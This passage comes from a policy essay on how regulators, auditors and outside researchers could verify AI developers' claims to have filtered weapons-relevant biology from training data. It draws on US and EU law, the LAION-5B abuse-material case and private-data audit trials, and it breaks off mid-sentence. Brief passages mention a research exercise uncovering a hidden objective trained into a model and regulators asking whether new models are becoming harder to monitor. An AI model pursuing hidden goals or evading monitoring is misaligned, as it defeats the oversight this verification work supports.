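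The early disclosures are vague. OpenAI's disclosure lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labelers. Orr likens such statements to what the legal scholar Evelyn Douek calls "transparency theater". He also thinks more detail of the same kind would not help much, because a list of contents doesn't explain why a company chose them. That criticism applies to filters too. Two companies that both report "filtering" may have excluded different biology material as hazardous, for different reasons, and those decisions determine what their models learn.

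AB 2013 has weak enforcement. As Shen and colleagues explain, it doesn't put any agency in charge of enforcing it. The state's attorney general would probably have to sue under a general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and then only for restitution or a court order. Someone worried about biological weapons could hardly show that a vague summary had caused her a financial loss.

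Even so, xAI challenged the law in court. It argued that the disclosures would give away its trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and that the state was forcing it to speak, in violation of the First. Orr reports that a federal court in California denied the challenge in March 2026 and that xAI is appealing.

SB 53, a separate California law that took effect on the same day as AB 2013, covers catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, which it defines as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The law does not require any developer to filter its data or to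 disclose whether it did.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. The ban suits filtering claims well because it applies to whatever a developer chooses to say on these subjects. If a large developer announced that it had removed weapons-relevant biology from the pretraining data to make a frontier model safer, but had never run such a filter, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so it would probably, and rightly, spare a company that honestly measured 98% recall on a poor test set.

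The ban has a gap where filtering matters most, among open-weight models. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the number format most common in training:

2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 operations

That is less than a tenth of the law's threshold, so a false statement about the gpt-oss filter would seem to fall outside SB 53.

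Unless the law requires developers to be specific, a ban on false statements may also encourage them to say less, because that is the safest way to avoid a penalty. A lawyer reviewing a system card would readily approve "filtered through our data processing pipeline" but would worry about "the filter caught 465 of 500 hazardous documents".

### The nutrition-label objection

Lawmakers and researchers often compare data disclosure to the nutrition label on food. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen and colleagues accept the comparison but argue, partly from the record of food labels in the United States, that disclosure laws rest on three fallacies.

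Lawmakers tend to assume that the information they require will serve their goal. When it falls short, Shen and colleagues call the difference a specification gap. For example, a person who wants to know whether a company trained on her personal data needs a way to query the dataset, but the laws they reviewed give her only general descriptions. Shen and colleagues don't examine goals related to hazardous content, but the gap there is at least as wide. Someone who wants to know how much dangerous biology remained in the data needs an estimate of the filter's recall, but Section 3.2 provides only a general description of measures against a different kind of content.

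Disclosure laws go unenforced when nobody checks what companies publish. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled foods at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A or C content. It later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Competitors sometimes took on enforcement themselves. The juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola for misleading claims about pomegranate juice, but regulators were investigating POM's own health claims at the time. Shen and colleagues argue that if an agency full of scientists could not keep up with checking vitamin labels, agencies with few AI experts will struggle to check claims about training data.

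The impact gap arises when disclosures are accurate but change nothing. Buyers may not understand them, or may have no better product to switch to. Companies may also respond in unintended ways. After US law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because overreporting it was less risky for companies than leaving it out.

The objection is strong, but parts of it apply less to hazardous content. Food regulators face hundreds of thousands of claims, whereas the Dublin lab lists 80 published summaries and 46 missing ones. An agency could read all 80 closely, though checking one claim against a training dataset would take far more work than testing a carton of juice.

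The problem of confused consumers also matters less here, because few people will choose a chatbot based on how biology content was filtered from its training data. The likely readers of these disclosures are biosecurity specialists, journalists, companies that build on the model, and regulators. Shen and colleagues themselves recommend standard forms and specialist intermediaries who can interpret them. The EU has a standard form, and the Dublin lab already acts as an intermediary.

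Shen and colleagues also point out that a company that fully discloses its data exposes itself to copyright suits, so it may prefer to risk a small penalty for saying too little. A filtering claim carries less risk of a suit, because the share of documents that a biology filter removed doesn't reveal whose books are in the corpus.

In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues defend the EU law on more practical grounds. They agree that the template has serious shortcomings but call it the best chance, for now, to see some of what goes into the leading models. They argue that if small open-source teams can fill it in properly, wealthy companies can too.

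That answers the complaint that disclosure is too burdensome, but it doesn't close the enforcement gap, because a complete form can still be false. The strongest reply is probably that a public statement makes other checks more useful. For example, an employee who knows that a filter skipped the later training stages can contradict a form that claims full coverage, but not one that mentions only "measures".

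For that, the template would need a question about hazardous content. The Commission has said it will revise the template where experience shows the need, and Blankvoort and colleagues have asked for more structured questions, though not on this subject. In a new part of Section 3, providers could state whether they removed lawful material because it might help someone cause mass harm. Those that did would name the kinds of material, the training stages covered and the share of documents removed. They would also give their estimate of recall and explain how they measured it.

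Such a question would go somewhat beyond the template's focus on legal rights, but it would fit one of the objectives in the notice, which is to let researchers evaluate the "potential risks and harms associated with the data used". A provider that had run no such filter could tick "no", and even that would be more than most system cards now disclose.

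## The case for confidential reports to a regulator

A public form can't include everything that a checker needs. The list of terms in a biology filter could lead readers to the papers that the filter removed, and competitors would like to know how a company cleans its data. A regulator can see the terms and the cleaning methods if the law requires it to keep them secret.

A regulator can also insist on an answer. A developer can avoid a penalty for a false public statement by keeping the statement vague. But an official who reads that OpenAI filtered GPT-6 Astra's data "through our data processing pipeline" can ask whether the pipeline included a filter for weapons-relevant biology, which training stages it covered, and how many documents it removed. If the law punishes incomplete answers as well as false ones, a vague answer also risks a penalty.

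Confidentiality should also make companies more candid. A developer might hesitate to publish that its filter missed 7% of the hazardous documents in a test, especially if its competitors publish nothing. It has less reason to hide the figure from an official who has asked every large developer the same question. That official could also compare the answers and notice if one company doesn't filter at a stage where the others do.

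The EU has roughly this kind of system, based on the AI Act and the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright and safety.

### The documentation form

In the transparency chapter, Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, set out a form that providers complete for each model and keep on file. It has three possible readers: the AI Office, national authorities, and "downstream providers", the companies that build products on the model. These are the fields most relevant to filtering:

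| Field | What the provider describes | Suggested length | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How data was obtained and selected | Methods for collecting, choosing and labelling data | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Data curation | Processing that turned raw data into training data | 300 words | All three |
| Unsuitable data sources | Any methods for detecting them | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
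| Size of the data | Number of tokens, documents or other units | A figure | AI Office (two significant figures), national authorities (one) |
| Training process | Main stages and design choices | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |

A biology filter fits best in the field on unsuitable data sources. The examples there are illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and personal data. Unlike the part of the Public Summary on illegal content, this field is open-ended, and what counts as unsuitable depends on the model's intended uses. A provider could reasonably decide that a lawful virology paper is unsuitable for a general chatbot, or that it is suitable. It could also write that it has no methods for detecting unsuitable sources, because providers have to describe such methods only "if any" exist.

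Four hundred words are plenty for a good answer. A provider could use fewer than a hundred to name the hazard, the method, the stages covered, the share of documents removed and the estimated recall.

Downstream providers receive the field on curation but not the field on unsuitable sources, and the curation field's example of cleaning is the removal of advertisements. A company building a tool for hospital laboratories might therefore never learn that the model's provider had removed a lot of virology. The company can ask for further information it needs to understand the model's limitations, and the model's provider normally has 14 days to reply.

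The AI Office doesn't receive the form automatically either. It has to ask, state its legal basis and purpose, and request only the items strictly necessary for its task. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. Providers must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after release, so an official could at least see whether a description of filtering had changed between versions.

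### What goes into a Model Report

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. The chapter's list of example safeguards begins with "filtering and cleaning training data", and its example of data to remove is text that could teach a model to misreport its own reasoning. The list item doesn't mention weapons, but chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm is one of four risks that every signatory has to assess. The chapter also encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, which is the aim of careful filtering.

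The Code requires signatories to have safeguards that are appropriate and robust enough against attacks such as retraining, given how they release the model, but it does not require them to filter pretraining data. The safeguard standard still favors filtering for open-weight models because attackers can train away their refusals.

Signatories describe what they did in a Model Report, a confidential document for the AI Office. It must contain a high-level description of the training data and a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable. It must also describe *all* the safeguards the provider implemented, how they meet the Code's standard, and their limitations. When a system card doesn't mention a biology filter, the reader can't tell whether one exists. But if a complete Model Report doesn't mention one, the provider either had no such filter or didn't count it as a safeguard,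 and an official can ask which.

The Code also ties the depth of testing to how much the provider relies on a safeguard. A company that releases open weights and argues that a filter makes them safe should have strong evidence that the filter works. A company that relies mainly on blocking dangerous requests may need to say much less about its data.

For every relevant test of the model, the report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for many more. The Code has no matching rule for training documents, so officials don't automatically see examples of what the filter removed or kept.

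A provider must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, without redactions except where national security law requires them. If the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days later. In that case it must first send an interim version that justifies the release but need not fully describe the safeguards. For an open-weight model, the AI Office could therefore receive the detailed account of the filter three weeks after release, when thousands of people may already have downloaded the weights.

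Providers must update the report when something materially undermines their reasons for releasing the model. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. If a provider continued training a filtered model on unfiltered scientific papers, and this materially changed what the model could do, the provider would have to finish updating the report before releasing the new version.

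More detailed information stays with the provider until the AI Office requests it. This includes a "detailed description" of each safeguard, which the provider must keep for ten years, and a record of the key decisions behind it. Smaller companies may put less detail in their Model Reports.

### Outside evaluators and public summaries

Signatories must let independent outside evaluators test a new model before release. The evaluators should get enough time (the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases) and information that includes "relevant training data" as appropriate. On paper this is a big improvement on normal practice, but the provider makes the first judgment about what is relevant, and the evaluators' job under the Code is to test the model, which doesn't include checking whether a filter ran.

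A provider can go without outside evaluators if it searches properly and finds nobody qualified, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. The second exemption applies only if the provider knows of no change in safeguards that could materially increase the risk, so a provider that had quietly dropped its biology filter between versions would have trouble using it.

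The public gets at most a summary. Signatories publish one "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove details that are commercially sensitive or would weaken a safeguard if published. The summary must describe the safeguards at a high level, but a sentence such as "we filtered our training data for safety" might well be enough.

### Who is covered

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has committed to Model Reports but not to the documentation form. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

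Companies that haven't signed the Code have the same duties under the Act and must show in some other way that they meet them. The AI Office can question them too, but it can't hold them to the Code's rules on what a Model Report must contain and when it is due.

The clearest filtering claim from a large developer, OpenAI's for gpt-oss-120b, may not have to appear in either document. Providers of models under a free and open-source license need the documentation form only if those models carry systemic risk, and the safety chapter covers only models that do. Article 51 of the Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the open-source Apache 2.0 license, and the estimate used above for California's SB 53 puts its training below that threshold. Unless the Commission classifies it as a systemic-risk model anyway, OpenAI probably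 doesn't have to give the AI Office either document for it.

### The AI Office's legal powers

The Act gives the AI Office three powers over model providers, set out in the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* pages. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes them as designed to escalate in sequence.

Article 91 allows the Commission, which includes the AI Office, to demand the documents that the Act requires providers to draw up. The Commission can also demand "any additional information" it needs to assess whether a provider complies.

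Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or use independent experts. It must first consult the AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states. It can then proceed if the answers under Article 91 were insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission can request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article contains no reference to training data.

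Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to add safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider facing these measures can offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. For example, if a developer offered to filter the data in every later stage of training to address such a risk, the Commission could require it to do so.

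The maximum fine is the same as for a missing Public Summary. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can impose it for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" or for refusing access to a model. Negligence is enough, so a company that wrongly told the AI Office its filter had covered all the data, without checking with the engineers who ran it, could be liable even if nobody intended to lie.

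In return, officials have to keep what they learn confidential. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* requires them to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only data that is strictly necessary. They must store that data securely and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion reassures companies but makes it harder to reopen a case. The Code's ten-year rule covers documentation but doesn't require a provider to keep the training corpus.

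### How an official could check a filtering claim

Suppose a provider writes in its Model Report that it removed weapons-relevant biology from all its training data, and cites this as a reason that releasing the weights is acceptable. The table shows how an official might check this and how clearly the law supports each step. The numbers refer to the five parts of a filtering claim: (1) the filter was run, (2) it covered all the data, (3) it caught most of the hazardous content, (4) the weights came from training on the filtered data, and (5) the model lacks the hazardous knowledge.

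| Step | Parts it helps check | Legal basis | How clear is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the classifier's specifications | 1 | Detailed description of safeguards under the Code; Article 91 | Clear for signatories |
| Ask for its error rates | 3 | Same | Very likely covered |
| Ask for filter logs and training records | 1, 2, 4 | "Additional information" under Article 91 | Probably covered, untested |
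| Ask for samples of removed and retained documents | 3 | Same | Untested |
| Run the filter on the AI Office's own documents | 3 | "Source code" under Article 92 | Untested |
| Test the model | 5 | Article 92 | Clear, once the conditions are met |
| Make the provider train an unfiltered comparison model | 3, 5 | None obvious | Doubtful |

The official would first look at what the filter targets, how the classifier works, and where the provider set the threshold. For the error rates, the official should ask for raw counts instead of an F1 score, and ask how the provider built the test set.

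With the logs, some of the checking is simple arithmetic. If the documentation form gives the size of the training data as 15 trillion tokens and the filter's logs cover only 12 trillion, then about a fifth of the data never went through the filter. This check could miss a smaller gap, because the form gives only two significant figures and "15 trillion" could mean anything from 14.5 to 15.5 trillion. A later stage of 100 billion tokens, like the last one before Beam's post-training, is smaller than the possible rounding error, so the official needs a separate count for each stage.

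The form can also help connect the records to the released model. It asks for evidence of the model's authenticity where available, such as a secure hash, which is a short code computed from a file that will change if the file is altered. An official who finds the same hash in the training records knows that the records refer to the released weights, but must still take the provider's word that those weights came from the data listed there.

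Officials would learn more about recall from reading documents than from reading logs, particularly documents the filter kept. Depending on how the official had drawn the sample of kept documents, a biologist who found a dozen dangerous protocols in it would have good reason to doubt a claim of 98% recall. The provider might object that Article 91 covers information about the data rather than the data itself, or that copies aren't strictly necessary. Some documents would contain personal data or be dangerous to circulate, so both sides might prefer officials to read them at the provider's offices.

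Officials could test a provider's filter without seeing the corpus by writing or collecting their own hazardous documents, keeping them secret from the provider, and running the filter on them. If the provider claimed 98% recall and the filter caught 300 of 400 documents, or 75%, the provider's test set was probably too easy. However, Article 92 provides for access to the *model*, and a provider could argue that the code for a data filter isn't part of it. Even a perfect score would show only that the filter works, not that the provider used it on all the data.

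Testing the model has the firmest legal basis, but it provides direct evidence only about part 5. Officials would need an unfiltered comparison model to isolate the filter's effect. Under the Code, evaluators should get access to the version with the fewest safeguards "if it exists", so a provider that had trained an unfiltered version would arguably have to share it. The Code does not require providers to train one.

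### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's first formal requests, on August 24, were about other subjects. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers of the most advanced models protect them from theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access developers give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen didn't name the companies. She said some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

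In November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after the safety incidents of recent months. The questions included how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

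None of these published subjects is the filtering of hazardous data. The requests are confidential, and a general question about how a company reduces risk could easily lead to one about its training data. But there is no public evidence that the AI Office has ever checked a filtering claim, so the steps in the table remain theoretical.

The EU is also writing more detailed procedures, but these would not yet settle the doubts about Articles 91 and 92. A draft regulation of October 12 covers access to evidence, business secrets and time limits for fines. Certain investigative steps would restart a five-year limit, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The draft implements the rules on AI *systems*, meaning finished products such as chatbots, rather than the rules on model providers. The two overlap because the AI Office now directly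 supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model. It can inspect those systems, but it is unclear whether an inspection of a chatbot could extend to the data behind its model.

Some proposals would have outsiders work within the developer. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams in frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). The European AI Office has invited people with experience of risk evaluations to sign up for a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models, in which evaluators would presumably work within the company rather than remotely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators.

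Embedding evaluators could be especially useful for checking filtering claims. An evaluator who is present when a company prepares its data can watch the filter run and see what enters each stage, rather than having to reconstruct the process months later. This would require access to the data pipeline, which none of these plans is known to include. Evaluators who arrive after the model is finished could test it more thoroughly than before and still know little about what the developer removed.

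### Limits of confidential checking

In November 2026, three AI policy organizations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to EU leaders about the most practical weakness of this system. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported it. According to Uuk's summary, the organizations argue that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as the computing power a company used and its test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

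Filtering claims would be among the harder declarations to verify. Even a small team would need at least one engineer who can follow a data pipeline and one biologist who can judge what it removed, and they would have to start again whenever the developer changed the pipeline or what it removed. The AI Office now has a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, Mätzler reports, and it can appoint outside experts for its own evaluations. Both should help, but Shen and colleagues' warning about agencies with few AI experts applies here too, because making a company hand over its logs achieves little if nobody has time to read them.

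Even with more staff, a regulator would still rely on the provider's own records. Large fines make deliberate lying risky, and consistency checks can catch careless errors, but a provider could pass most of the checks in the table if it trained on a second, unfiltered source of data and kept that source out of every log. To detect this, an official would depend on a whistleblower or on test results too good for a model that had supposedly never seen the material. A company with thousands of employees would find it difficult to keep such a secret, which gives some protection but doesn't prove that the data was filtered as claimed.

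Providers also make many of the judgments that officials would need to question. Martino Lena argues that the Code specifies when a company must disclose something but lets the company decide what is relevant. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which developers make choices about values as well as technical matters. The choice of threshold for a biology filter would be a good entry. The Code already requires signatories to keep a record of key decisions about risk and show it on request. But officials can't ask about a decision unless they know it was made, and a standard list would help with that.

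People outside the regulator don't learn what the official found. If the AI Office checked a developer's filter and was fully satisfied, a biosecurity specialist in another country would see the same short sentence in the system card as before. She couldn't tell whether the claim had passed a careful check or had never been examined. A fine or a recall might become public, but she could infer very little from the absence of either.

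Outside evaluators can fill a small part of this gap. The Code requires signatories to give some of them free access to a model after release, and a company can't normally delay their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators see the model and its reasoning but not the training data, so they can report on the model's knowledge but not on how the developer filtered the data.

The AI Office could publish a one-line result for each filtering claim in a Model Report, stating whether it had examined the claim and which of the five parts the evidence supported. A result such as "parts 1 and 2 supported by logs, part 3 not examined" would reveal no threshold, search term or document, but it would show the specialist how much of the developer's claim the Office had checked.

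## The case for letting auditors inspect the data

Officials who check a filter usually have to keep what they learn to themselves. An independent auditor could examine the same documents, code and logs under a confidentiality agreement and then publish a conclusion. Inspection also lets outsiders find unwanted material in data that somebody said they had cleaned, as has already happened with a dataset that anyone could download.

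### LAION-5B

In March 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION took the links from Common Crawl, so some were likely to lead to child sexual abuse material.

LAION said it had filtered its dataset for illegal content. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) wrote that they had used CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image matches a text, "to filter out such samples". They also warned that harmful images were likely to get past automated filters, and advised people to use the dataset only for research. In the launch announcement, also called *LAION-5B*, Beaumont (2022) promised to remove illegal content only "to the possible extent".

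*LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021), which announced a smaller predecessor, gives the fullest description of the filter. CLIP compared each image with a list of categories that included "selfie" and "landscape" as well as sexual ones. If either of the two closest categories was sexual, the filter tagged the image as sexual or uncertain. It then dropped a tagged image if the caption contained words related to children, or if CLIP matched the image to categories suggesting a minor.

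Schuhmann looked at samples of what the filter had dropped, found many harmless images, and concluded that the procedure was "very conservative". But these false positives don't show how much the filter missed. In another check in the same announcement, LAION labelled 3,456 images by hand and found 12 sexual ones, of which the automatic tag had caught four, a recall of 33%. Twelve images are too few for a reliable estimate, and neither check measured abuse material directly. Still, the filter looked for minors only in images it had already tagged as sexual, so it would usually have missed any abuse material that the tag missed. Schuhmann thought the errors were no problem because sexual images made up less than 1% of the total.

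In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, published its own check, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). US law forbids most researchers to view child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and nobody on the team did, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Thiel started from LAION's published estimate of how likely the image at each link was to be unsafe. He sent links with high scores to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that computes a fingerprint of an image, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view the material, confirmed matches where it could. Thiel then searched the dataset for images that resembled the confirmed ones.

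The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). It found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). When a researcher had earlier raised the alarm about a caption in the dataset, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosted it, replied that people had spent a lot of time looking for abuse material without finding any.

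LAION (2023) called its filters "rigorous" and took the dataset down. The following August, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after comparing the dataset with lists of hashes from child-protection organizations and from Thiel:

| Source of the list | Hashes | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
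| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, without duplicates | | 2,236 |

The findings of an inspection depend heavily on what the inspector already knows to look for. An inspector with only the British list would have found less than 1% of the matches and might have called the dataset nearly clean.

LAION called 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. Thiel called his own count "a significant undercount", partly because no list of hashes is complete. Both can be right, since LAION's bound covers only images that the organizations already knew about.

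LAION could do this matching without opening any links because it had hashed the original images in early 2023 to protect the dataset against tampering. But according to the datasheet for *LAION-5B*, LAION did not save the raw data, so nobody can now measure the original filter's recall.

The vast majority of the matches had unsafe scores above 0.99. LAION's classifier had therefore recognized the images as sexual, and the filtering probably failed because it didn't recognize that they showed children. Outsiders could tell this only because LAION had published its scores and method along with the data. A developer that publishes none of these will look better than LAION did, whatever its data contains.

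Auditors would find it harder to inspect data for hazardous biology than for child abuse images. Child-protection organizations have spent years building lists of known abuse images, and experts mostly agree on what belongs on them. No comparable list exists for weapons-relevant biology.

### An audit of open text

Researchers have inspected public text corpora too. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, took one million pages each from Common Crawl and from C4 and FineWeb, two corpora derived from it. The makers of C4 and FineWeb had filtered out pages containing certain hateful and sexual keywords. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the pages into three groups. "Toxic" pages promote harm or explain how to do it, "topical" pages discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, and the rest are safe. The table gives the share of toxic pages, including some of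 the categories:

| | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All toxic pages | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

FineWeb contained less than half as much toxic sexual content as the raw crawl, but almost as much toxic content overall. Its share of pages on self-inflicted harm, such as extreme dieting, was higher. One likely reason is that quality filters also remove many harmless pages, such as shopping sites, which raises the share of everything that remains. A statement that FineWeb's developers had "filtered harmful content" would have been true but misleading about the result.

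These percentages are estimates, because the auditors' classifier makes mistakes. On 491 pages that two experts had labelled, it caught 79% of the toxic ones, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. It caught only 61% of the pages in the hate and violence category. The study covered only English, and none of its categories was designed for weapons-relevant biology, so a virology paper would probably count as safe. Anyone auditing FineWeb for hazardous biology would have to write new definitions and build a new test set, but they wouldn't need permission.

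### Searching data that stays private

For a private corpus, the auditor and the developer have to agree on what the auditor can see. Shen and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An auditor with membership access can ask whether a given document is in the dataset, one with subset access receives samples, and one with full access receives all of it. EleutherAI and OpenMined tried another arrangement, in which the auditor's code runs on all the data without the data being moved.

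In the trial that EleutherAI describes, the group played the part of the developer and hosted a private training dataset of more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web pages. The UK's AI Safety Institute had supplied others that were rich in sensitive information about three biological agents. The evaluator used PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for working with data that somebody else holds:

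1. The evaluator received mock data, which had the same structure as the real dataset but none of its contents.
2. The evaluator wrote a search program in Python and tested it on the mock data.
3. The evaluator submitted the program to EleutherAI, which could approve it or ask for changes.
4. The approved program ran on the real data, on EleutherAI's side.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary. No documents left its servers.

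The evaluator could in principle ask anything a Python program can compute. In this case it asked whether the dataset contained information about *Bacillus subtilis* (a harmless soil bacterium), influenza virus or respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which stood in for more dangerous agents. The program used TF-IDF, a standard search method that gives more weight to words frequent in one document but rare in the rest.

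It flagged about 60 documents. Because EleutherAI knew which documents contained the sensitive material, it could score the search:

| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

EleutherAI wanted to know whether the material was present, and a mediocre search can be good enough for that. If a dataset holds ten relevant documents and the search has an independent 57% chance of finding each, the chance of missing all ten is about 0.02% (0.43^10). But the search's misses weren't independent. Many of the missed documents were about products and reagents, so the search might have found nothing in a dataset that contained only pages of that kind. It would also be a bad way to count what a filter left behind.

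A real evaluator would not have those recall figures, because nobody would know which documents were hazardous. EleutherAI concluded that evaluators should measure how well their method works before they run it on a hidden dataset. They can't use the mock data for this unless somebody adds realistic hazardous examples to it.

The trial is good evidence that a developer can answer detailed questions about its data without handing it over. It is weaker evidence about how a company would behave, since EleutherAI wanted the project to succeed. A commercial developer could reject an awkward program by citing confidentiality, or ask for changes until the program no longer found much. An auditor's report should therefore list the queries the developer refused and the results it withheld.

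### Inspection under court order

Companies have opened their training data to outsiders when sued. In 2024 the authors Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Paul Tremblay, who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, reached an agreement that let their representatives examine its training data at its San Francisco headquarters. According to Futurism, OpenAI had never before let an outside party view this data. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a federal magistrate judge adopted the agreed rules, under which the inspection took place in a secure room, on a computer with no connection to the internet or other networks.

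In another dispute, a court ordered OpenAI to produce a dataset called English Colang. The law firm Debevoise, in *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), says that the court sealed details such as the dataset's size, which OpenAI considers proprietary. The court also told both sides to file an updated security protocol to protect the data from cyberattacks. In the *New York Times* case against OpenAI, a court had allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code on similar terms, in a room with no internet connection.

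These cases weaken the argument that training data is too large or too sensitive for any outsider to examine. The same arrangements could protect a filter's code or its list of search terms. But unlike a biosecurity auditor, the plaintiffs had a legal claim that entitled them to evidence and knew which books they were looking for.

Even a search for a known book can go wrong. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector without technical training might look only for exact strings of words and so miss a reworded copy. An auditor looking for hazardous biology needs to search by meaning, which would require bringing suitable software into the room and getting enough computing power to run it. A protocol written for lawyers looking up titles may not provide for either. Litigation is also a poor way to inform the public, because the parties may settle and the inspectors can't freely publish what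 they saw.

### Proposals for frontier audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI, proposes making inspection routine. Private auditors would verify companies' safety claims using non-public information, including training records, the allocation of computing power and staff interviews. A few members of the audit team could see the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarize it for them. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms.

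The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for frontier developers. Level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on what the company tells them. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

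An audit of a filtering claim could reach Level 2 with existing methods. The auditor would read the filter's code, compare its logs with the list of training datasets, interview the engineers who ran it and examine samples of the data. Under the proposal, audit findings would also state the conditions under which they hold, and expire when those conditions change. For a filter, the obvious condition is that the developer adds no unfiltered data. A finding about a model's pretraining data should lapse when the developer trains the model further on new scientific papers.

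An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends disclosure of financial ties, limits on people moving between companies and auditors, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body that audits the auditors. It also recommends that auditors set their own criteria. That would matter a lot for filtering, because a developer that supplies both the definition of "hazardous" and the test set has largely decided the result in advance.

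Access to training data can help auditors in ways that more testing of the model may not. Goyal and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed. However, the researchers designed the exercise to have a discoverable answer, and nobody has published a comparable audit of a frontier company's filter.

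### How much a clean random sample proves

Suppose an auditor gets full access to a filtered corpus of 10 billion documents. Nobody can read them all, so she draws 300,000 at random, and specialists find nothing hazardous in them. If the specialists missed nothing, she can be 95% confident only that the full corpus contains fewer than about 100,000 hazardous documents.

If a fraction *p* of the corpus is hazardous, the chance that *n* random documents contain no hazardous ones is

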